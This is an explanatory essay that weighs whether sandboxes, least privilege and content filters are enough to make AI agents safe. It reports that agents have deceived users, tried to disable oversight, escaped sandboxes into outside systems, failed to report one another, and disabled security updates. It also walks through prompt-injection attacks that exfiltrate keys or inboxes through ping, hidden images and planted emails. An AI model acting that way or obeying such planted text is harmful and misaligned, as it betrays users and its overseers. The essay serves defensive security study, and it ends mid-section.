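# Are Content Moderation and Access Control Enough to Make AI Agents Safe?

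## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell (the program that takes typed commands to a computer), a web browser or an email account. Companies deployed agents in sharply rising numbers in 2025, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Their spread brought a dispute about safety. Security engineers have decades of experience limiting what a program or an employee can access, and companies that run chatbots have some years of experience filtering text. Some writers and security practitioners hold that these practices already deal with the risks of agents and that no new safety concepts are needed.

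The position is hard to test when stated that loosely, because after almost any accident someone can point to a permission that nobody should have granted. A testable version has to start from how agents work and where existing controls act on them.

### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives a short definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". (LLM stands for large language model.) *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, follows one small job through Codex, the company's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

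Before the model receives that request, the software around it, called the harness, builds a much longer prompt. The prompt lists the available tools, names the folder the agent is working in, and describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user for permission. The user's sentence comes last. The model processes all this and outputs a tool call, in this case a request to run a shell command that prints the contents of README.md.

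The model cannot run the command itself. A tool call is text in an agreed format. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the harness finds that text in the model's output, executes the function it names, and returns the result as more text. So Codex runs the command, adds the contents of the README to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model can then request an edit, read the result, and request another. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, in this case a note that it has added the diagram. A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The agent's trajectory is the full record of what it read, which tools it called, and what they returned.

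A chatbot given the same request would return a diagram as text, and nothing on the computer would change unless the user pasted it into the file. Bolin points out that an agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. Bengio and colleagues say the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI is that "they can act". NIST, the US standards agency, made the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked for evidence about systems whose actions leave persistent changes in the world outside them and excluded ordinary chatbots.

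### The four controls

Most of the controls in question are forms of access control, meaning rules enforced outside the model about which actor may do which operation on which resource. An operating system that blocks writes to a folder is a control in this sense, and it works even if the model tries to write there. An instruction in the prompt to leave the folder alone is only a request, which the model may ignore. Codex has both kinds of protection.

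**Least privilege** means giving an actor only the access its task needs. It applies before the loop begins, when someone chooses the agent's tools, files and passwords, and again at every tool call, when software checks the request against that choice. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. A least-privilege policy for this task would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session.

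A **sandbox** is an isolated environment in which an agent's tool calls run. It limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. In OpenAI's documentation for one version of Codex, which Bengio and colleagues cite, network access is off by default and the agent can edit files only in the active workspace. But Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools that a user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

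A **permission prompt** is a request for a person to approve a tool call after the model makes it but before the agent executes it.

A **content classifier** is a model built to moderate chat. It labels the text going into and coming out of another model as allowed or disallowed.

These controls differ in how reliable they are. A well-built access rule or sandbox gives the same answer to the same request every time, while a tired person is less consistent and a classifier makes some errors. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that error rates are a security problem because even if a gatekeeper correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

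### Attackers, and agents that go wrong without one

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. The loop makes this possible. When Codex opened the README, the file's contents went into the same prompt as the user's request, so a planted line telling the agent to send passwords to an outside address would have gone in too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an email version in which hidden instructions in a phishing message cause an agent that monitors the inbox to download malware.

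A blanket ban on following instructions found in files and web pages would stop many of these attacks, but it would also stop much ordinary work. An agent learns to use a new tool by reading the tool's documentation, which consists of outside instructions. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble identifying the source.

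Misalignment occurs when a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer or user did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent assigned to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. NIST lists this kind of risk separately from attacks, describing it as the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten a system's security. Within-permission harm is harm of this kind that an agent causes using only the access it was granted, with no attacker involved. It is harder for existing controls to handle than most attacks because there is no intruder to keep out.

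### The claim, stated exactly

The reduction claim is that every agent risk is either bad text, which content moderation handles, or an improper action, which ordinary access control handles.

If "improper" just means "harmful", the claim is true by definition and therefore useless, because every harm an agent does is either something it wrote or something improper it did. The substantive part of the claim is the word "handles", which requires that somebody can identify the improper actions in advance, using rules that access control can enforce.

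For a given task, consider every course of action an agent could take, from the first tool call to the last. Let U be the courses of action that do the job acceptably and H the ones that do harm. The reduction claim requires a set of access rules, fixed before the task, and a content classifier that together let through nearly all of U and essentially none of H. Permission prompts are included, because a rule can return "ask a person" as well as "yes" or "no".

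Safety and usefulness are each trivial to achieve without the other. An agent with no tools can't do harm through them, and an agent with unlimited access is as useful as it will ever be. The claim can therefore fail either because harm gets through or because the agent becomes useless. Critics tend to focus on harm, but the GitLab example shows how quickly usefulness can suffer. If the user then asks for a summary of issue 745, the policy for posting a comment no longer fits. The user can clear the agent's context and start again with a new policy, which is safe but discards whatever the agent had learned. Alternatively, the policy can change while the agent keeps working, with text from strangers already in its prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues treat doing that securely as an open research problem.

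The reduction claim needs rules fixed before the task because its appeal was that safety would not depend on a model's judgement. Bengio and colleagues define least privilege for agents more flexibly, as a scope that adjusts as the task evolves, and that may well be better engineering. But something has to decide on each adjustment. If a person decides, that is a permission prompt. If a program decides by criteria that someone wrote earlier, the rules are still fixed in advance, just more complicated. If a model decides by judging what the task now seems to require, safety depends on the model's judgement.

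Content moderation and access control must meet a high standard to count as enough, but they don't have to prevent every harm. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, defends a version of the view that they are enough, while granting that some organisations will supervise their agents badly and that agents will cause some harm. A company that gives an agent the password to its payroll system for no reason doesn't refute this view. Evidence against it would come from cases where competent people used these controls well and still had to either accept the harm or give up the task.

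### Sufficiency and novelty

People who argue about the reduction claim often debate two questions at once, whether these controls stop the harm (sufficiency) and whether anyone needs a concept that security and moderation lack (novelty).

Whether access control is enough and whether agent safety needs new concepts are separate questions. A bookkeeper with authority to pay invoices can pay a false one to a friend. Locks and passwords don't prevent this, because the bookkeeper is supposed to have access. But dealing with dishonest bookkeepers didn't require a new field. Security people call the problem an insider threat, and firms use audits and second signatures. If agents misbehave in just this way, access control is insufficient, but the problem is not conceptually new. Conversely, someone might need a new idea about agents to write access rules that then work perfectly well.

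In official guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to manage agent security within established cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline, reasoning that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. This leans towards the reduction claim on novelty. But the same agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which suggests they doubt that the established controls are enough. Christodorescu and colleagues mildly disagree with the claim on both counts. They find that traditional principles can thwart many attacks on agents, but that some classes of attack raise new problems that need new solutions.

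The reduction claim also has a strong version, that these controls suffice and no new concepts are needed, and a weak version, that they are necessary and should come first. A person can accept the weak version and reject the strong one, as the Australian Signals Directorate, which calls strict adherence to least privilege critical, appears to do. Confusing the two versions leads to mistakes about what the evidence shows. If a sandbox stopped an attack, that is a good reason to use sandboxes, but it does little to show that sandboxes and the other controls are sufficient. Likewise, a harm that no restriction on permissions could have prevented does not justify granting permissions freely.

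### Three questions for any incident

A reported incident bears on the strong version only after someone has asked three things about it:

1. Did the access rules permit the harmful step?
2. Could an access rule written beforehand have forbidden the step and left the task possible?
3. Would a content classifier have flagged it?

If the answer to the first question is no, the rules prohibited the step and enforcement failed, perhaps through a hole in the sandbox or a stolen password. How much that counts against the claim depends on whether better enforcement of the same rules was feasible. If the rules did permit the step, a yes to either of the other two questions means the case doesn't count against the claim, because the right control existed but nobody used it. If both of those answers are no, the case is a counterexample to the claim that these controls are sufficient. It doesn't show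 that the problem is new, since security researchers may already have had a name for it.

In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs "because its permissions allow this action". A content classifier would probably have let the request through, since it reads like housekeeping. But a rule could easily have stopped the deletion, either by denying the agent access to the firewall logs, which it did not need to delete to install patches, or by making it refuse orders from outside the IT group. The agencies class this scenario as a behaviour risk, but by the test it is a permissions mistake, so it does not refute the reduction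 claim.

The uptime agent is a harder case. Suppose it administers the server and has proper access to the update settings. Then the rules permitted it to switch off updates, and a command that changes a setting contains no text for a moderator to object to. The answer therefore depends on the second question, and specifically on whether a competent administrator who knew the task would have written a rule against switching off updates beforehand, without having heard the story. Even then, the rule may get in the way when the agent has a good reason to postpone an update, such as a faulty patch. A rule that allows sensible postponements must also prevent the agent from postponing updates over and over.

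## Who holds this view, and what are their reasons?

Few people defend the strong version of the reduction claim outright. Most writers who seem to are making a narrower claim, either that familiar methods can keep agents under control or that agents require no new technology. They also concede points that are inconsistent with the strong version.

The programmer Colin Walters comes closest to holding this view in *Agent security is just security* (2026). A developer had written that nobody had yet built the tools to let an agent have one thing and not another. Walters replies that those tools are more than a decade old. A container can isolate an agent from the rest of the computer just as it isolates any other program, and the user then adds only what the agent needs, such as one password file that it can read but not change.

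But Walters grants that agents bring some new risks, and that handling their passwords probably requires new tools. An ordinary program gets a few fixed passwords and seldom leaks them unless an attacker takes it over completely. An agent's needs are much less predictable, and a prompt injection can make it leak the passwords it has. So Walters claims that nobody needs to reinvent containers, which is very plausible, but not that containers are enough.

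### Supervising agents like employees

*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, by Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, makes the fullest case that familiar methods are enough. Published by 7 August 2025, it responds to a 2024 warning from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition might force companies to stop paying people to check what AI systems decide. Lee thinks companies have a better option, because they have always delegated work to people who might pursue their own goals.

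One way to supervise such people is to limit what they can reach. A new employee gets a key to one office and a login for some files. Employers can't be too strict, since one person does many jobs in a week and nobody can predict everything they will need. Lee argues that this kind of limit, called least privilege, is easier to apply to agents. A company can start a fresh copy of the agent for each task, put it in its own sandbox with only the files that task requires, and delete the copy if the work is bad. Nobody has to approve each step. Lee had found such approvals unhelpful when he used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He often didn't understand its requests for permission to run commands, and he ended up giving blanket approval to many common commands.

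The risk returns when the work leaves the sandbox, so Lee's other safeguard is to check it first. Many software companies already run automated tests on new code, have an experienced programmer review it, release it to perhaps one percent of users, and undo it if something breaks. Lee sees the same pattern in other high-stakes decisions, where someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. An agent might one day design a factory in five minutes, but building the factory would still take months, so a week spent reviewing the blueprint would add little to the total time. The review would be useful even if the agent were the better engineer, because the chief executive may know things that nobody wrote down, or may realise on seeing the blueprint that she forgot to mention a goal.

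Lee therefore thinks it doesn't matter very much whether agents can scheme. Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that several leading models would deceive users and try to disable oversight when researchers gave them conflicting goals. Lee accepts this finding but argues that organisations also employ dishonest, self-serving people, and existing oversight limits the damage they do.

Lee is close to the strong version on novelty. He is more careful about sufficiency, since he expects agents to cause some harm, and his methods go beyond what the reduction claim allows. Holding code back until a reviewer approves it is a permission prompt on a large scale. Automated tests, staged releases and the ability to undo a change are neither access control nor content moderation.

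### Defences downstream of the model

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. They doubt that companies can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

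Their example is phishing. An attacker who wants to trick someone at a large company uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, write each of them a tailored message, and exploit the accounts of those who fall for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is doubtful for the last task, since it is hard to see a legitimate reason to use stolen passwords, but it is true of writing the email. Neither a model asked to write a persuasive email nor a classifier that reads only the request can determine whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a fraud.

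Giving the model more context, such as access to the user's personal data, might help it judge, but it would also violate the principle of least privilege and create new ways to steal that data. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences downstream of the model, where attacks arrive: filters on incoming email, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and training for staff. They argue that these defences, which already work against human attackers, will also protect against misaligned AI.

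The phishing example weakens the reduction claim's account of bad text, because screening at the model fails, but it supports the case for access control. That support is limited, because defences built to keep outsiders out of a company do less against an agent that the company has let in and given a password.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that least privilege applies to AI, but they also want much more, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and actions that people can reverse. They reject human approval of every action because either the human ends up approving actions without really checking them or the company loses to a less careful rival. They also credit AI safety research with many new ideas, such as using language models to judge whether a proposed action is safe and building systems that learn when to refer a decision to a person. They therefore hold the weak version of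 the claim and are somewhat open to new concepts.

### Principles from 1975

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, draw on a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that set out eight principles for designing secure computer systems. These include least privilege and complete mediation, which requires checking every access to every resource, not only the first. To show how such principles apply to agents, Zhang and colleagues designed a framework called AgentSandbox.

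Suppose a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris for under $2,000. In AgentSandbox, a long-lived agent keeps the user's card and passport details and never deals with the outside world directly. It starts a temporary agent for the trip, and a filter between the two passes on only the data the booking requires. The temporary agent searches for flights, and a compromised search tool returns the fares along with instructions to transfer a $500 fee and email someone the user's social security number. An undefended agent may obey. AgentSandbox rejects the payment because it breaks the rules for the task, and the agent goes on to book the flight. The system then discards the temporary agent, along with anything an attacker planted in its memory.

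Zhang and colleagues compared this design with simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 realistic tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 44% |
| A classifier that halts the agent when it detects an injection | 37% | 7% |
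| Removing tools that the task seems not to need | 71% | 9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82% | 4% |

The classifier stopped most attacks, but it also stopped the agent from finishing most of its ordinary work. Removing whole tools, a crude form of least privilege, also blocked ordinary work, but less of it. AgentSandbox did better because it could allow a tool while blocking particular uses of it.

This is good evidence for the weak version, at least against the one style of attack in the comparison. It can't support the strong version, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's own agent is "intrinsically benign" and that all attackers are outside. They also say that fixed access rules quickly become inadequate, since an agent's plans change as it works. AgentSandbox has a firewall with fixed rules, but a language model writes the finer rules for each task, and an optimiser revises them based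 on the results of earlier tasks. Those finer rules depend on a model's judgement, which should be unnecessary if the reduction claim is right.

### The strong argument, reconstructed

None of these writers argues for the strong version in full. Their reasons do fit together into an argument for it, though, with four premises:

1. **Precedent.** People have long experience of getting useful work from employees and programs that they don't fully trust.
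2. **Indifference to cause.** A control that blocks an action blocks it whether the agent is under attack, mistaken or scheming.
3. **Enforceability.** Software outside the model can check every rule that safety requires.
4. **Parsimony.** If existing controls do the job, new concepts add cost without making anyone safer.

Someone could reject one of these and still think least privilege an excellent idea. The strong version needs them all.

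### How far does the precedent reach?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and two other organisations, provides the best evidence that old security lessons apply to agents. The researchers analysed eleven real attacks on agents and matched each to established security principles that the system had violated. In one attack, instructions hidden in a code file told Claude Code to read secret keys and pass them to ping, a command that tests a network connection. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran ping without asking. Ping then looked up the address it had been given, and the lookup request carried the keys to the attacker's server.

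But secure information flow, which governs where data may go after a program has read it, was at issue in all eleven attacks, while least privilege was at issue in only a little over half. Access control decides whether an agent may read the keys, and an agent may well need to read them. Tracking where the keys go next is also an old idea in computer security, but it is hard to apply here because a language model mixes everything it reads. At present the only safe assumption is that any output may contain information from any input. The precedent supports the claim that the ideas are old, but it also suggests that safety requires more of them than access control.

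The comparison with employees has a similar weakness, because employers rely on far more than keys and passwords. An employee can lose a salary and a reputation, and may go to prison for fraud, while a temporary copy of an agent risks none of these. Colleagues also report each other, but after agents in an OpenAI test coordinated on a message board in 2026, the software engineer Martin Fowler remarked in *Fragments* (2026) that none of them had reported the rest. However, developers can examine a model's internals, which no employer can do with staff. Narayanan and Kapoor count this among the defender's advantages.

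Readers of Understanding AI also questioned whether human review would last. One commenter argued that people routinely defer to experts, and that workers who keep hearing about superhuman AI will defer to it. Someone who appears to be Lee replied that some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them, and that the profession learned to check. Another reader observed that nobody wants a bodyguard whose decisions have to wait for review. The person replying conceded that combat is one of the harder cases, and predicted that armies will automate the decision to fire at an assigned target while generals keep the decisions about strategy. Lee's argument from the slowness of factories is sound for factories, but it doesn't cover work where the delay itself causes harm.

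Even if agents were just like ordinary software, that would be only limited reassurance. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) notes that software far more predictable than agents has a long history of security failures. He expects that making agents acceptably secure will take years.

### Does it matter why an agent misbehaves?

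Controls that block actions mostly work the same way whatever causes an agent to misbehave. If a sandbox has no route to the internet, an agent inside it can't send out a customer list, whatever caused it to try. Rescorla lists three ways an agent can turn against its operator: the model or its provider may be malicious, the agent may make an error or follow a badly phrased instruction, or an attacker may feed it malicious input. Rescorla advises planning for all three by treating the model as maximally malicious and limiting what it can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adopts the same policy and sets out to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". Such controls have an advantage over methods that require someone to work out a model's goals.

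However, the argument covers only prohibited actions. It doesn't help with an agent like the dishonest bookkeeper, whose permissions allow false payments as well as real ones.

The cause of a mistake also matters in code review. Lee finds it reassuring that companies designed their code review to catch human programmers' mistakes, since agents make mistakes too. But the behaviours Apollo Research reported, in the passage Lee quotes, include deliberately introducing subtle mistakes. An agent hiding a flaw can put it in code that the tests don't cover, whereas an honest error can turn up anywhere. The argument that safeguards work whatever the cause is therefore strong for sandboxes but much weaker for code review, where Lee's scheme needs it just as much.

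### Can anyone write the rules?

Lee thinks least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to people, but Christodorescu and colleagues think it is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, and its developer knows which permissions they require. A language model can carry out almost any task, so the permissions it needs change with the task. No developer is there to write a policy for each task, only a user who may know nothing about security.

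These views are compatible because they concern agents that do different jobs. A coding agent can usually work on a copy of the project, and Lee says its sandbox needn't contain any real user data in most cases. An agent that answers someone's email needs the actual email. As Rescorla puts it, the capabilities that make agents more useful also make them more dangerous. Fresh copies and sandboxes reduce the danger with the least loss of usefulness when the task needs little contact with the outside world.

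Some rules are hard even for an expert to write. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, uses the example of asking someone to fetch a coffee. Nobody adds that the coffee shouldn't arrive next month or be snatched from a stranger, because a person would know. The essay concludes that nobody can list all the restrictions, and that a creative AI will find the ones left out. This overstates the problem for access control, which can forbid everything except a few chosen actions, so that a forgotten case is normally blocked. But the allowed actions can still need restrictions that nobody has thought of. For example, an agent with permission to spend money in a café can order forty coffees until someone sets a limit.

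*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which makes the best case for enforcement outside the model, concedes most of this. An instruction such as "do not take harmful actions" depends on context in a way that formal policy languages can't express. A language model could interpret the instruction, but it would be as unpredictable as the agent it was checking. The paper proposes software that would translate ordinary instructions into formal rules and verify the translation, but presents this as an open research problem. For now, the enforceability premise is known to hold for only some rules.

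### What if the agents are more capable?

One commenter on Lee's article objected that most of his controls would not hold against highly capable AI systems. The commenter argued that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving its plans, perhaps by producing good ones so reliably that people stop checking closely. Someone who appears to be Lee replied that the core disagreement in the debate is between people who think enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle and those, like him, who think knowledge, relationships and physical resources matter relatively more. Lee writes near the end of the article that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence or in a sudden takeoff of AI abilities.

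Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar forecast. They don't think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea, and they predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. On both accounts, the case for familiar controls holds only if the forecast is right.

The objection applies to sandboxes even without superintelligence, because an agent only has to be good at finding software flaws. Rescorla reports Mozilla's statement that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around their network restrictions and broke into outside systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that this failure doesn't show containment is impossible, because those sandboxes violated known principles by giving the agents an unchecked route out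 through a shared service. The reply is fair, but it defends only correctly built sandboxes, which the paper acknowledges are difficult to build.

### Is anything new needed?

The sharpest argument from parsimony is about "agent firewalls", products that use AI to watch what an agent does and block dangerous actions. Zack Korman (2026) advises against them in *Agent firewalls are the wrong abstraction*, reasoning that permissions could have prevented any action that can be recognised as dangerous on its own. That seems right for an agent that deletes a production database. But the argument leaves out actions whose danger depends on what came before them, such as the persuasive email in the phishing example.

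*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) focuses on those cases. It treats security as a property of an agent's behaviour over time and across the components it interacts with, and calls for moving from checking single actions to reasoning about how actions combine. If that is correct, Korman's argument rules out one product but leaves the larger problem unsolved.

The weak version faces much less opposition. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, bases its advice on defence in depth, least privilege and complete mediation, and finds that agents increase the need for all three. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) likewise sets out security principles for each layer of an agent system and ends with technical problems that need more research.

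Parsimony is a good reason to try old tools first, but it can't show that they work. The people who have tried hardest to apply them to agents keep adding to them. Walters wants new tools for passwords, Zhang and colleagues built a policy engine that learns, and Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from AI safety research. One could call these additions better engineering rather than new concepts, but that position no longer rules out anything a safety researcher would want to build.

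## What do least privilege and sandboxes stop, and what do they cost?

Access control works best against prompt injection. An attacker who plants instructions in an email or a web page usually wants the agent to do something the user's task doesn't require, such as sending files to a stranger. If the agent lacks the access to do it, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instructions.

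### Three ways to stop the same theft

Suppose an email agent can summarise new messages, search the user's old mail and send replies. A spam message arrives with a hidden instruction to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The agent opens the message to summarise it, so the instruction enters its prompt. The agent then searches the inbox and calls the tool that sends email.

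The theft depends on three things that Willison (2025) lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of the three in one session (a run that keeps the same context) until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta also broadens the third to include any change the agent can make, so the rule covers planted instructions to delete files or move money.

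The email theft fails if the agent lacks any one of them:

- If the agent processes only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, the spam never enters its prompt.
- If the agent runs in a test environment with no real mail, it obeys the instruction and finds nothing worth stealing.
- If the agent can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, it gathers the private mail but can't deliver it to the attacker.

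In the last two cases, the attack fails even though the model follows the attacker's instructions. This is a big advantage over products that try to detect injections. Willison notes that vendors advertise detection rates such as 95%, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

Each fix also removes something the user may have wanted. An assistant that ignores strangers will miss a new customer's enquiry, and one that writes only to known addresses can read the enquiry but not answer it.

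Designers can also misjudge which of the three an agent has. A single tool may supply all of them, as Willison found with a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments from strangers, open the user's private projects, and publish changes that others could see. Ways for data to leave are especially easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which planted instructions entered the app's long-term memory and made it display an invisible image. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so loading the image sent the conversation to the attacker's server.

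### The confused deputy

Ordinary permission checks miss these attacks because the agent has permission. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In a phone example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an app without permission to see the user's location gets it through the settings app, which has permission. The phone correctly checks the settings app's permission, but the request started with the first app.

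Ji and colleagues also built a smart-home version. The owner asked an agent to read messages left by guests, and one guest had left an instruction to open the front door. The agent had the authority to open it, though the guest did not. The attack remained practical even against a model that its developers had trained to resist injections.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that engineers can't fully repair this confused deputy, though they can usually repair others. He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Databases process commands and data differently, so programmers can ensure that whatever a visitor types is treated only as data. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction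 between commands and data. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use.

David C recommends a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion, which is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A guest's message could then never get the agent to open the door, because the guest isn't allowed to open it. The rule also prevents an agent from taking useful actions on a stranger's information, such as paying a genuine invoice from a new supplier. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

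### Narrow credentials and isolated machines

An agent usually reaches an online service by presenting a credential, such as a password or an access token. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how much an agent's access depends on the type of token. With one common type of GitHub token, a coding assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. To summarise the open issues in a single project, it needs only two read-only tools in that project.

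An attacker reportedly exploited an agent's excess permissions by putting a malicious instruction in a public GitHub project, which led the agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. With a token limited to reading the public project, the agent could still have followed the instruction and requested the private files, but GitHub would have refused.

Credentials can also expire. Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity with minimal permanent access, and to add further permissions only for the workflow that requires them. This addresses an ordinary failure, in which a team gives an agent read access to find problems, later grants it broader access than necessary to fix them, and never reviews the decision. Expiry removes the leftover permission, but doesn't prevent misuse while the permission lasts.

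Sandboxes work at a lower level and cover everything the agent runs inside them. They are particularly useful for agents with a shell, because listing every dangerous command is impractical. If the network is off, no command can send a password out, including commands like ping that nobody thought of as a way to send data. But a sandbox can't tell whether the data sent through a permitted channel is safe to share. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still get the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. Sandboxes can also have security flaws, as the 2026 break-ins showed.

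### One policy, step by step

Finer rules can limit how an agent uses a tool, as well as whether it has the tool. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a policy. The policy lists which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Progent blocks any call that the policy doesn't allow.

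In their example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject line "TODOs for the week". The email asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

| Tool call | Policy at that step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the email from alice@gmail.com | Allows only this search | Allowed; the to-do list reveals which tools the agent needs next |
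| Look up the user's Slack name | Now also allows reading emails, this lookup and posting to Slack | Allowed; the name is "alice" |
| Read the 20 latest emails | Slack posts may now go only to alice | Allowed; one email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com |
| Email the inbox to eve@evil.com | Contains no rule allowing email | Refused |
| Post the summary to alice on Slack | Allows Slack posts to alice | Allowed |

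After the refusal, the agent receives an error message reminding it of the user's task, so it carries on and posts the summary. If the planted instruction had been to post the inbox to Eve on Slack, Progent would have blocked that too, because the rule for Slack names the recipient.

The policy changes twice during this task, and a language model proposes both changes. To prevent an attacker from using these changes to gain access, Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that checks logical formulas. If the new policy allows no tool calls that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and requires approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the model that proposes the changes.

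However, the legitimate expansion in this example also came from text in an email. The to-do list led to a request for the Slack tools, and the malicious message could lead to a request for the email tool. The solver correctly identifies both as expansions, but it can't determine which one the user would want, so whoever approves them has to work that out.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) makes permissions finer in another way, by dividing up the resource. Each permission combines an action with part of a resource, such as reading the events for 15 October 2026. When the agent makes a call, the application works out what access the call requires. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if no required access remains.

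Least privilege helps with mistakes as well as attacks. An agent asked to find room in a calendar for a meeting might delete existing events. Under AC4A, the user can let it read the calendar and create events but not change or delete any. Even so, an agent that can see only this week may learn about next week from an event marked "weekly". Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient", which is almost word for word the weak version of the claim.

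### Tracking where data came from

A rule about recipients works when someone knows the right recipient in advance, but the agent often has to find the address in a document that an attacker could have altered. CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, deals with this by recording where each piece of data came from.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. Another model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a name or an address, but can't call tools. Separate software then runs the program, labels every value with its sources and who may read it, and checks those labels before each tool call.

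Suppose a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to the address in some meeting notes that an attacker has edited. A planted instruction to send the whole inbox as well has no effect, because the model reading the notes can't add to the existing list of steps. The attacker can still replace the address, but the software blocks the message if the report's label doesn't list the new address as a permitted reader. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient as its example of what CaMeL prevents.

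This design suits tasks whose steps follow from the request. It suits Alice's to-do list much less well, because the model writes the plan before the email is read, so the plan can't include the steps the email calls for.

Christodorescu and colleagues observe that CaMeL also needs tools whose names describe meaningful actions, such as "send email", so that people can write rules about them. Many browser agents instead act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking a certain spot on the screen is close to useless. A system called ceLLMate avoids this problem by checking the requests that the browser sends to websites, which reveal what a click does.

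### What the tests found

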